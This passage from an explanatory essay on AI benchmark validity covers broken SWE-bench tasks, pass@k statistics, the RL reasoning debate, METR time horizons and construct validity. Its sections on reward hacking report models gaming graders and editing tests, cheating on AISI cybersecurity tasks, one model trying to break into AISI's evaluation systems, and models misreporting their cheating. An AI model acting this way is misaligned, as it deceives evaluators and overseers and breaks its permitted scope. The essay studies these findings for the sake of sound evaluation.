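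An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI had these tasks reviewed in two ways. In the first, AI agents inspected each project and ran its tests several times, and a researcher made the final judgment. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five experienced software engineers assessed each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

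Most of the faults fall into four groups. Some tests require details of the solution that the description never specified, and some descriptions leave out a requirement that the tests enforce. Both faults tend to make correct solutions fail. Other descriptions point the model towards the wrong behaviour. Some tests check too little, so an incomplete repair can pass. The engineers picked this last fault as the main one in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents picked it in 4.1%. The filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, so it may have been worse at finding tests that are too easy to pass.

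A score of 80.3% means passing about 587 tasks. If between 200 and 249 tasks are broken, only 482 to 531 are sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken ones, and perhaps more than 105. Some of those passes may be incomplete repairs that weak tests failed to catch. Others may have come from guessing or recalling an unstated requirement. The audit doesn't give separate counts, but neither kind of pass is good evidence of programming skill.

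OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro and advised developers to examine results on it carefully. It would like experienced programmers to write new benchmarks from scratch, because tests taken from a project's history were written to check one particular change, not every valid solution. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish its audit results, any hidden requirements in its tests, and a second score on a cleaner subset of tasks. The second score seems especially useful because it would show how much of a model's lead depends on doubtful tasks.

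### When experts read the code

Even a sound set of tests checks only part of what programmers care about. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR asked four maintainers of three software projects to review 296 changes written by AI models. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change, and maintainers decide which ones go into a project.) The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

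The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had accepted years before, and approved 68% of them, so expert reviewers also make errors, or at least disagree with each other. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so that a rate of 34% became 50%. This is the correction given earlier with *f* = 0.32 and *p* = 0. It assumes that maintainers never approve bad work, and that they reject good work equally often whether a human or a model wrote it.

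Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. On average, the automatic grader's scores were about 24 percentage points higher than theirs. The grader seemed to reject good work only rarely. When maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests, they found good work for only 1 of 27 problems.

Whether a rejected change was a false pass can depend on what the benchmark is meant to measure. Some changes didn't fix the reported fault, or broke other code, and those are false passes on any reasonable view. Others worked but were untidy or ignored the project's conventions. They are false passes only if a pass is supposed to mean the project could use the code as it stands.

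METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of better work. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while a human programmer usually gets comments and revises the code. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later ones may do better.

### Accident and aim

Nothing suggests that X-VLA stopped above the bell because of how the grader worked. A language model agent, however, can sometimes find out how its work will be graded and aim for a good grade instead of doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking or cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses "cheating" for any shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules, without implying that the model intended to deceive.

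To tell whether a model got a false pass by accident or by aiming at the grader, a tester can adapt Harding and Sharadin's test for trying. The tester changes the grader, keeps the task the same, and gives the model the same chance as before to learn how the grader works. A model that passed by accident will do the same thing again and may now fail, while a model that was aiming at the grader will change what it does to suit the new one.

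Training can produce cases in between, in which a model repeats behaviour that a faulty grader rewarded, without any information about the present grader. Anthropic found that around half of the computer-use environments used to train Claude Mythos 5.1 either rewarded exploitation or made it possible. On new tasks of this sort, the model exploited the environment about 15% of the time.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) makes exploitation easier to recognise by altering programming tests so that they contradict the task's description. A solution that follows the description cannot pass, so any pass must come from following the tests instead or getting round them. The alteration sometimes breaks the test files, and *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) had to drop 54 of 348 tasks in one part of the benchmark and 66 of 348 in another for this reason. *EvilGenie* (2025) notes that in many of the reported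 exploits, the model corrected a test that really was wrong. The models had been told not to do this, but it is hardly the same as faking a solution. *EvilGenie* also found exploitation on ordinary, solvable problems, where some wrong solutions passed even tests that the model had never seen.

### How often it happens

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that all five models examined tried to cheat in some of its cybersecurity tests. The tests require a model to break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of characters. The grader checks only the string, not how the model got it. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the share of runs with an attempt ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, none of these attempts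 has inflated its published results, because its staff read the transcripts.

Without such checks, cheating can inflate scores substantially. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 published cybersecurity tasks and audited every run. Models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, so the pass rate without cheating was 26.1%. Instructions and warnings reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), a set of machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts, models took the shortcut more than half the time, and a prompt about valid methods lowered that rate by only about six percentage points.

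Attempts to cheat can also be far more common than successes. In the coding environments used to train Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's monitors flagged attempts by recent models in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes. In a large family of such environments, cheating earned a reward in only 0.06% of Mythos 5.1's episodes, and in 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. Only rewarded cheating would bias a score, so a cheating rate is little help in judging a benchmark result unless it was measured on that benchmark and counts the attempts that worked.

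The newest models seem to do this less. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes results from an OpenAI test of whether a model goes beyond what it is allowed to do when a task is very hard or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48.2% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) also reports that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat. But OpenAI cautions in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

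Asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable. AISI found that models did not consistently admit to cheating, and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either.

### What an exploited pass shows

An examiner who discovers an exploited pass still has to decide how to score it. METR (2026) faced this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol when estimating its time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes half the time. The same set of runs gave three answers:

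| Treatment of exploited passes | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR normally counts such passes as failures. But it didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement, and the highest is far beyond what its tasks can measure.

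When a model passes a task by exploiting a loophole, counting the pass as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Counting it as a failure accurately records what happened but may underestimate the model, which might have done the task properly without the loophole. Excluding such passes is fair only if the exploited tasks are like the rest, and in METR's case it removed all the data on several of the longest tasks. The best remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again, as Anthropic did with the leaked BrowseComp questions.

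A pass gained by exploiting the grader can still be an achievement of a different ability. If the model was aiming for marks and got them by skilfully finding a flaw, its success is apt in Sosa's sense, although it is no evidence of the intended competence. The skill involved depends on the flaw. Finding an answer left in plain sight takes very little. AISI describes a more impressive case, in which a mistake in the set-up had made a task impossible. The model tried to get into AISI's own evaluation systems and set off a security alert, and AISI thinks the attempt could have worked against less secure systems.

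A model that passes a hacking test by breaking into the wrong computer has shown a skill close to the one being tested, whereas skill at finding software flaws would be irrelevant to a test of arithmetic. But the pass doesn't show that the model could have broken into the right computer, which may have been much better defended.

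## Success through repeated attempts

Even with a sound grader, a program can get full marks without having the ability the test is meant to measure, as the guesser does with its 2,000 tries at each sum. Language models often get several attempts too, and the same attempts can produce a very high or very low score, depending on how the tester combines the results.

### Three ways to count attempts

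Because a model's answers are sampled, it can pass an item on one run and fail it on the next. With an agent, a small early difference, such as which file it opens first, can change the rest of the run. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove the variation. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models 161 practical tasks, such as scheduling and retrieving data from several services. Each model tried each task three times at temperature zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 80.8% of the tasks at least once but only 55.9% all three times, so its result depended on the run for about a quarter of them.

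Suppose that a model has probability *p* of passing an item on any one attempt, and that its attempts are independent. Then

pass@1 = *p*

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

pass^*k* = *p*^*k*

The chance that all *k* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so pass@*k* is the chance that at least one succeeds. The chance that every attempt succeeds is pass^*k*. The two measures move apart quickly as *k* grows:

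| Model | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random among four options | 25% | 94% | nearly 100% | 0.002% |
| Succeeds on 2% of attempts | 2% | 18% | 87% | nearly 0% |
| Succeeds on 90% of attempts | 90% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 43% |

A model's score on a whole benchmark is the average of its scores on each item, so two models with the same pass@1 can have very different results over repeated attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) compares a model that has a 50% chance of solving each problem with one that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but the first has a pass@10 of 99.9% and a pass^10 of 0.1%, while the second has 50% on both.

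Testers don't know *p*, so they have to estimate these measures from a limited number of attempts. If *c* of *n* attempts are correct, the obvious method is to put *c*/*n* into the formula in place of *p*, but this makes pass@*k* too low on average. The standard method, which Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, use with 64 attempts per problem, is to consider every way of choosing *k* of the *n* attempts and find the share of choices that contain at least one success:

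estimated pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. If fewer than *k* attempts failed, every choice of *k* attempts contains a success and the estimate is 1. The estimate is unbiased, so over many repetitions of the test it would average to the true value.

Suppose a model gets 2 of 10 attempts right and the tester wants to estimate pass@5. There are 252 ways to choose five attempts, and 56 of them contain no success, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 77.8%. Using the observed 20% success rate to calculate 1 − 0.8⁵ would give 67.2%. By the same reasoning, the unbiased estimate of pass^*k* is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where *c* is the number of successes in *n* attempts.

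Which measure matters depends on what happens when an attempt fails. Someone who lets an agent manage a calendar needs it to succeed every time, and pass@*k* can hide a serious loss of reliability. Ye and colleagues made up to 60% of agents' calls to outside services fail at random, with errors or slow responses. The three models they tested could still usually finish a task at least once in three attempts, so their pass@3 hardly changed. But their pass^3, which requires all three attempts to succeed, fell by up to 24 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 held up best, with its pass^3 falling from 70.8% to 56.5%.

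### Sampling error and the best of many runs

A score based on random attempts is uncertain, and so is one based on a random selection of items. For *N* items with *n* attempts at each, the standard error of the average score is

standard error = √[(*V* + *W*/*n*) / *N*]

*V* is the variance of the success probability *p* across items, and *W* is the average of *p*(1 − *p*), which measures how much results vary between attempts at the same item. The formula assumes that the items are an independent random sample from a larger population.

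In the earlier example, the model has a 90% chance on 50 items and a 50% chance on 50 others, so *V* is 0.04 and *W* is 0.17. With one attempt per item, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval around a score of 70 would run from about 61 to 79. Ten attempts per item reduce the standard error to 2.4 points. More attempts can't reduce it below 2 points, because the 100 items might be slightly easier or harder than the population they came from, and only adding items reduces that source of error.

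Reporting only the best of several runs also biases the score upward. This model's score on the same 100 items has a standard deviation of about 4 points from run to run. The best of ten runs is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the model's true average, so a model that truly averages 70 would typically be reported at about 76. The same thing happens if a developer tries 20 equally good prompts, or saves 20 equally good versions of a model during training, and reports the highest score, which would typically be about 78.

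Reporting the best of ten runs differs from pass@10, which credits the best attempt at each item separately. This model's pass@10 is almost 100%. Readers can at least interpret a figure labelled "pass@10", but a 76 from the best of ten runs looks like an ordinary score.

It is reasonable to look for the prompt that suits a model best, as Harding and Sharadin recommend, but it is a mistake to report the score that led to the choice. Running the chosen prompt again on the same items removes the advantage of a lucky run, but the prompt may still suit those items unusually well, so it is better to use new ones. METR does this when it tests software skills. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures on a small set of development tasks, then measure the model on a separate, larger set.

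### Who picks out the right attempt

A model that finds a correct proof on 2% of its attempts has an 87% chance of finding at least one in a hundred attempts. This is useful only if someone can find the correct proof among the wrong ones.

If the proofs are in Lean, a program can check every step. Together, the model and the checker form a system that makes up to 100 attempts, rejects the bad ones and produces a valid proof 87% of the time. In the other 13% of cases, it reports that it found none. With no limit on attempts, it needs 50 on average. Such a system succeeds reliably even though each attempt will probably fail. OpenAI's agents had this advantage when searching for their Navier–Stokes proof, since a computer could check the result.

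Suppose a model answers four-option questions by guessing, and only the examiner has the answer key. If the model guesses ten times per question, the right answer will be among its guesses 94% of the time, but the model can't tell which guess is right. If it has to submit one answer, it will be right 25% of the time. It reaches 94% only if the examiner uses the key to pick out the right guess.

Many real checkers are imperfect, and they have to be very good to be useful when successes are rare. Suppose a checker always accepts a correct answer but also accepts a share *a* of the wrong ones. If the system hands over the first answer that the checker accepts, the chance that this answer is right is

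*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*a*)

If each attempt has a 2% chance of being right (*p* = 0.02) and the checker wrongly accepts one bad answer in ten, only 17% of accepted answers are right. That rises to 67% if the checker wrongly accepts one in a hundred, and 95% if it wrongly accepts one in a thousand. More attempts make it more likely that the checker will accept something, but they don't make the accepted answer more likely to be right. When software tests are weak enough to pass incomplete repairs, a model that keeps trying until the tests pass may succeed only because of the tests' errors.

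A system without a checker can take a vote among its own answers. If a model is right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority of 11 attempts will be right about 75% of the time. But if it is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right about 25% of the time, so voting lowers its accuracy. Voting also fails when the correct answer turns up in 2% of attempts and one particular wrong answer turns up in 30%.

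Models aren't naturally good at judging which problems they can solve. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) asked several small and medium-sized models to choose between answering a question and passing it to a stronger system. The models tended to attempt questions they couldn't answer. After being trained to make this choice, one of them, Qwen3-4B, chose correctly on 87.8% of mathematics problems.

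To decide which choices were right, the researchers had to define when a model counts as able to answer a question. They gave it five attempts at each question. For open-ended mathematics they required one correct answer, but for multiple-choice science they required three, because guessing is more likely to succeed there. The stricter threshold is sensible, since on a four-option question random guessing would produce at least one correct answer in five attempts 76% of the time, but at least three only 10% of the time.

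A reliable system may still owe its success to the checker rather than the model. If the guesser from the addition test is paired with a checker that can verify sums, the two will add almost perfectly, but the checker has to be able to add, and any source of random numbers could replace the guesser. A tester can check how much the model contributes by replacing it with a random generator and keeping the checker, much as parts were swapped in the example of the model with a calculator and a tutor. The addition system then works as well as before, but the proof system stops working, because random text almost never forms a long valid proof. The model therefore deserves much of the credit for the proof, even though it fails on 98% of its attempts.

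### How reliable is reliable enough

Von Kriegstein holds that achievers must act in a way that makes success likely. A single attempt at a proof with a 2% chance of success doesn't meet this condition, but a hundred such attempts with a checker do. A person who starts such a search, knowing roughly how often the model succeeds and that Lean will reject its mistakes, has as good a reason to expect success as most people have when they start a project. Someone who collects ten guesses without a way to choose among them doesn't have that reason.

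Von Kriegstein considered letting the threshold for competence fall as tasks get harder. A model that proves one open conjecture in fifty attempts might then count as competent at research mathematics, while one that books the right flight in 49 attempts out of 50 might not count as competent at booking flights. That matches how people talk, but a user learns very little about either model from it. Reporting the degree of competence, which von Kriegstein prefers to any threshold, is more useful.

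Dragoi and colleagues propose Cover@τ, the share of problems on which the model succeeds in at least a proportion τ of its attempts. Someone who needs 80% reliability can look up the share of problems that reach it. They also prove that the area under the curve of Cover@τ against τ equals pass@1, and that pass@*k* is a weighted average of the curve's height, with more weight on low success rates as *k* grows. At *k* = 100, half the weight falls on success rates below 0.7%.

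### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

The choice between these measures is central to a dispute among researchers about whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives a model new reasoning abilities or only makes it succeed more often at what it could already do. In this training method, the model makes several attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely, which raises pass@1.

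In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt or a few, but the original base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the share of practice problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) from 26.1% to 42.5%, but lowered the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256).

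An invented example shows how the curves can cross. Before training, a model has a 10% chance of solving each of 100 problems. After training, it has a 60% chance on 80 of them and no chance on the other 20. Its pass@1 has risen from 10% to 48%, but its pass@*k* cannot exceed 80%, and the base model overtakes it at 16 attempts. Training has concentrated the model's attempts on approaches that often worked and removed some that worked only occasionally.

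Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models. On one competition test, a base model could solve nearly all the problems that its trained version could. The base model also assigned fairly high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, so it might well have written them itself. By contrast, distillation, which means training a model on worked solutions from a stronger model, improved scores at every number of attempts.

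One objection is that the base models were guessing. Answers in the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would get a given problem right within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the working behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models had solved. In an easier set of school problems, 24 of the 25 such problems that the base model had solved had at least one correct answer with sound working. In the 2024 AIME, five out of six did, leaving out an ambiguous case. The curves also crossed on programming problems, where a guess is very unlikely to pass the tests.

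Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, found more correct answers that came from guessing. They counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the working were correct, and had another language model judge the working several times. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The 2025 problems are especially good evidence because they appeared after the base model's training data ended. On two easier tests, the base model could already solve the problems within a few attempts. On Minerva, the training did not improve results, perhaps because it used only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

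These results depend on the judge. If it sometimes approved flawed reasoning, that probably helped the base model more, since it produced more of it, and the real gap may be larger. But the judge could have created part of the gap if it favored the writing style that this training produces. Wen and colleagues checked some of its verdicts on the hardest problems by hand and found them fairly reliable.

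Dragoi and colleagues show how badly guessing can distort the comparison. One of their tests consists of probability problems whose answers take only 30 different values. A base model "solved" all of them within 8,192 attempts, as a random guesser almost certainly would. They then compared models on five kinds of mathematics problem that differed from those used in training. The table gives percentages:

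| Model | pass@1 | Problems solved in at least 20% of attempts | Problems solved in at least 80% of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.3 | 14.9 | 1.1 |
| After standard reinforcement learning | 17.9 | 22.7 | 12.0 |
| After a version that encourages varied attempts | 28.3 | 33.6 | 23.3 |

At any level of reliability that a user would care about, the trained models were well ahead.

Later work has supported both sides. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small model got wrong at temperature zero before training and right afterwards. Even before this training, the model solved all 29 within 64 attempts and succeeded on 23.5% of single attempts. Much of the early gain in the paper's experiments came from learning to format answers, though longer training also improved reasoning modestly. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training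 Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points and lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%.

Training might not reach new problems because the usual method compares each attempt with the average of its group. If every attempt at a problem fails, none is better than the rest and the model learns nothing from them. Le, Hua and Chawla (2026), in *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering*, discuss a remedy that includes half of the solution in the question. The model then has some successes to learn from, but it can come to depend on the hints. When they removed the hints, the pass@8 of two small models on their training problems fell by 27 and 11 percentage points.

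Other remedies seem to work better. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training can't teach a model anything about such problems without some external structure. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), training in stages enabled a model to solve an entire family of artificial puzzles designed to require unfamiliar strategies. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites an earlier project, ProRL, which argued that prolonged training can enable a model to solve problems that its base model fails even after many attempts.

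Zhai and colleagues think both sides are right about different tasks. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to search a small collection of documents. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts, the base model solved 77 of 100 such questions and the trained model solved 81. Both models solved 84 of 100 mathematics problems, which were not part of the training and were attempted without the search tool.

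The difference of four questions is weak evidence. The trained model solved five questions that the base model missed, and missed one that the base model solved. On mathematics, where training made no difference to the total, each model solved three problems that the other missed, so luck alone can produce differences of about this size. Failing 64 times also doesn't show that a model can't solve a problem, because a model that succeeds on 1% of attempts will fail all 64 more than half the time.

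The deeper difficulty is defining what it means for a model to be unable to solve a problem at all. Zhai and colleagues count a problem as within a model's ability if the model would eventually solve it given unlimited attempts. But a language model normally gives every token some probability, however small, so by this definition a base model can already solve every problem whose solution it has room to write, and training could never add an ability. UNIFORM, the program that picks tokens at random, could solve them all too. Yue and colleagues accept that random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution, but reply that their base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is affordable. This reply is fair, but it makes the boundary of a model's abilities depend on the price of computing.

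If an ability means success at a useful rate, much of the dispute goes away. Training that takes a model from 1% to 60% on a type of problem gives it an ability it didn't have, even if the base model could already produce every step of its new solutions. The large-*k* results still matter to people who have a checker and can run many attempts, because the base model may be the better choice for them. These results are also a good reason to look for training methods that preserve variety. Most of these experiments used models of at most 32 billion parameters and modest amounts of training, so they don't establish what much larger training runs can do.

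### METR's time horizons at 50% and 80%

The required level of reliability also makes a large difference to METR's time horizons, which are among the most widely quoted measures of AI progress. METR pays skilled people to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time. If *t* is the time a task takes a person and *h* is the model's 50% horizon, the curve has the form

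P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where a larger *b* means that success falls off more steeply as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the value of *t* at which the same curve reaches 80%.

According to METR figures quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% therefore divides the horizon by about five and a half. Extending the same curve to 99% would give a horizon of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could ruin the result.

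On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its pass^6 (the share of tasks solved on all six attempts) was therefore about one third, and its pass@6 (the share solved at least once) was about two thirds. So a 50% horizon of about two hours doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. Running GPT-5 again with a good checker would help on the tasks with mixed results, but probably not on those it always failed.

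Horizons have grown quickly since then. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide partly because METR's task set had few very long tasks and the model could already do most of the tasks in it. METR came to regard any measurement above 16 hours on that set as unreliable.

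In November 2026 METR published an update based on a set with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that means a 50% success rate on 40-hour tasks, and success falls with task length as steeply as it did for GPT-5, the 80% horizon would be a little over 7 hours. The steepness may have changed, but METR has found very similar trends in the 50% and 80% horizons.

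The human times are uncertain too. METR usually averages only the successful human attempts, which also selects the best runs. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data and found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the rate of progress is better established than the horizon of any one model.

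METR's update also included tasks that no program can grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Repeated attempts help much less with work like this, because a person has to read every design to find out whether any are good.

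## What a high score entitles one to claim

Developers rarely announce that a model passed 90 particular items out of 100. They announce that it is good at mathematics, which is a much bigger claim and depends on four things:

1. The model really passed those items.
2. It passed them by doing mathematics.
3. The items fairly represent mathematics.
4. The ability carries over to the work that people want done.

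Any of these can fail even if the earlier ones hold. If each has a 90% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is only 66%. Yet AI researchers mostly report a benchmark result as if it were the capability, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

### Construct validity

Psychologists faced the same problem when they tested people. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, asked how a tester can defend a test of something nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety. By contrast, an employer who uses a block puzzle to choose workers only has to check whether high scorers turn out to be good workers. No single observation defines anxiety. It is a construct, an attribute that psychologists think people have and expect to show up in test results.

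In their example, students' scores on a certain test correlate 0.50 with how much their palms sweat after they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. If the tester only wants to predict sweating, that figure is enough. If the tester says that the test measures proneness to anxiety, someone can object that it measures academic ambition. The two explanations predict different results when the threat is to the students' money instead of their grades. Other evidence counts against ambition, since the scores agree with friends' ratings of how tense each student is and are almost unrelated to social class or career aims.

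Such findings form the network of relations that Freiesleben wants researchers to describe for models. Cronbach and Meehl say that showing a test measures a construct requires a "rigorous (though perhaps probabilistic) chain of inference". Two of their methods suit language models particularly well. One is to observe how people reach their answers. If students often misread the questions in a mathematics test, a low score may not reflect their mathematics. The other is to examine the effects of coaching. If coaching for an intelligence test also improves a pupil's schoolwork, the rise in the score is evidence that the test measures intellectual ability, but if it improves only the score, the test is a poor measure of that ability. The experiment in which Olmo 3 was trained on story problems but got no better at detective puzzles was a check of this kind.

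They also hoped that testers would put numbers on validity. Suppose that creativity by definition has nothing to do with knowledge, and that a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring the correlation shows that at least 16% of the reliable variation in scores is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with success at practical puzzles that need some creativity, then tentatively at least 36% is relevant, which puts the true share between 36% and 84%. Few psychologists have followed this advice, as Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, so AI researchers who borrow the idea are adopting a practice that is rare in its own field.

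### How benchmark makers defend their tests

*Measuring what Matters* systematically reviews how language-model benchmarks compare with this standard. It started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and narrowed them down to 445 that introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one. Then 29 experts answered a fixed set of questions about those papers.

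Most papers (78%) defined what they were measuring, but almost half of the definitions concerned something whose meaning is disputed, such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12% took all their items from easily available datasets. Only 16% of the papers used error estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About half (53%) gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure.

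These percentages are rough because two experts reading the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and because the review left out benchmarks that companies publish without a conference paper. But only a great deal of disagreement could raise the 16% to an acceptable level.

Readily available test items can misrepresent an ability in ways that are hard to notice. Students sit the AIME competition without calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, and a model's score won't predict how well the model calculates with large numbers. In *ECBD*, Liu, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) mention tests of stereotyping that include plain facts, such as that most people in Afghanistan are Muslim. A model that prefers such a sentence to the alternative isn't showing prejudice. Liu and colleagues want benchmark makers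 to describe, justify and support every choice, from how they define the capability to how they add up the marks.

The review's verdict on GSM8K, a test of grade-school math problems, is a good example of how to read a benchmark. The review finds GSM8K generally valid for measuring performance on such problems. But GSM8K's makers also recommend it for investigating reasoning, and the review calls for a clearer account of how performance on these problems bears on reasoning.

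### How far a score should change someone's mind

The force of a 90% score depends on what else could have produced it. Suppose an examiner is about to give a model a 100-item chemistry test and considers four possibilities. The model may have the ability, it may have seen the answers in training, it may rely on a cue in the items, or it may have none of these advantages. By Bayes' theorem,

P(explanation | score) = P(explanation) × P(score | explanation) / P(score)

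The table uses invented probabilities. Memory and cues are patchy, so they produce a score of 90% less often than ability does.

| Explanation | Before the test | Chance of scoring 90% | After scoring 90% | After also passing fresh items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the ability | 30% | 80% | 67% | 86% |
| Remembers the answers | 20% | 40% | 22% | 0% |
| Follows a cue | 10% | 40% | 11% | 14% |
| None of these | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

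The product is 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24 for ability, 0.08 for memory and 0.04 for the cue. These add up to a P(score) of 0.36, so the probability of ability given the score is 0.24/0.36, or 67%. An examiner who hadn't thought of memory or cues would have been almost certain that the model could do chemistry.

The examiner now writes 50 new items to the same specification and sets the pass mark at 40 correct answers. A model that can answer 90% of such items will pass about 99% of the time. A model that memorized the old answers and can answer only 40% of the new ones has practically no chance of passing. A pass therefore practically rules out memorization and raises the probability that the model has the ability to 86%. The probability is no higher because the new items still contain the cue, so a model that relies on it could also pass.

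If the new items are no harder than the old ones and the model fails them, the probability that it has the ability drops to about 3%. If the new items might be harder, so that an able model would pass only 70% of the time, a failure leaves the probability at 47%, while a pass still raises it to 81%. Doubts about difficulty therefore weaken the evidence from a failure much more than the evidence from a pass.

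When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's hacking skills, it added two new benchmarks with fresh items because the model's exposure to past software flaws could have affected its results on the existing ones.

### The sceptics

Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, argues that benchmark scores are a poor guide to general ability and that language models lack robust reasoning. Much of the case against benchmarks rests on Goodhart's law, which says that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Practice on an IQ test raises people's scores but makes the test worse at predicting how they do on other tasks, and developers can fit a model to a test far more thoroughly than a tutor can coach a pupil. Fodor also cites interviews with 19 policy analysts, researchers and industry professionals who had used benchmarks when adopting or developing models. Most had trouble relating the benchmark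 questions to the work they cared about.

Fodor's best evidence is an experiment in which researchers generated logic problems by two methods that differed too subtly for people to notice. BERT, an early language model, solved nearly all the problems from the same method as its training examples. It did much worse on problems from the other method, and was close to chance on the harder ones. It had learned statistical quirks of the first method instead of the logic. Fodor thinks that any sample of complex problems has such quirks, and that nobody can find and remove them all.

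Mitchell's criticisms are more about method. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* she recommends six habits from the study of babies and animals: guarding against anthropomorphism, designing controls for rival explanations, varying the test items, investigating mechanisms, separating competence from performance, and studying errors and negative results.

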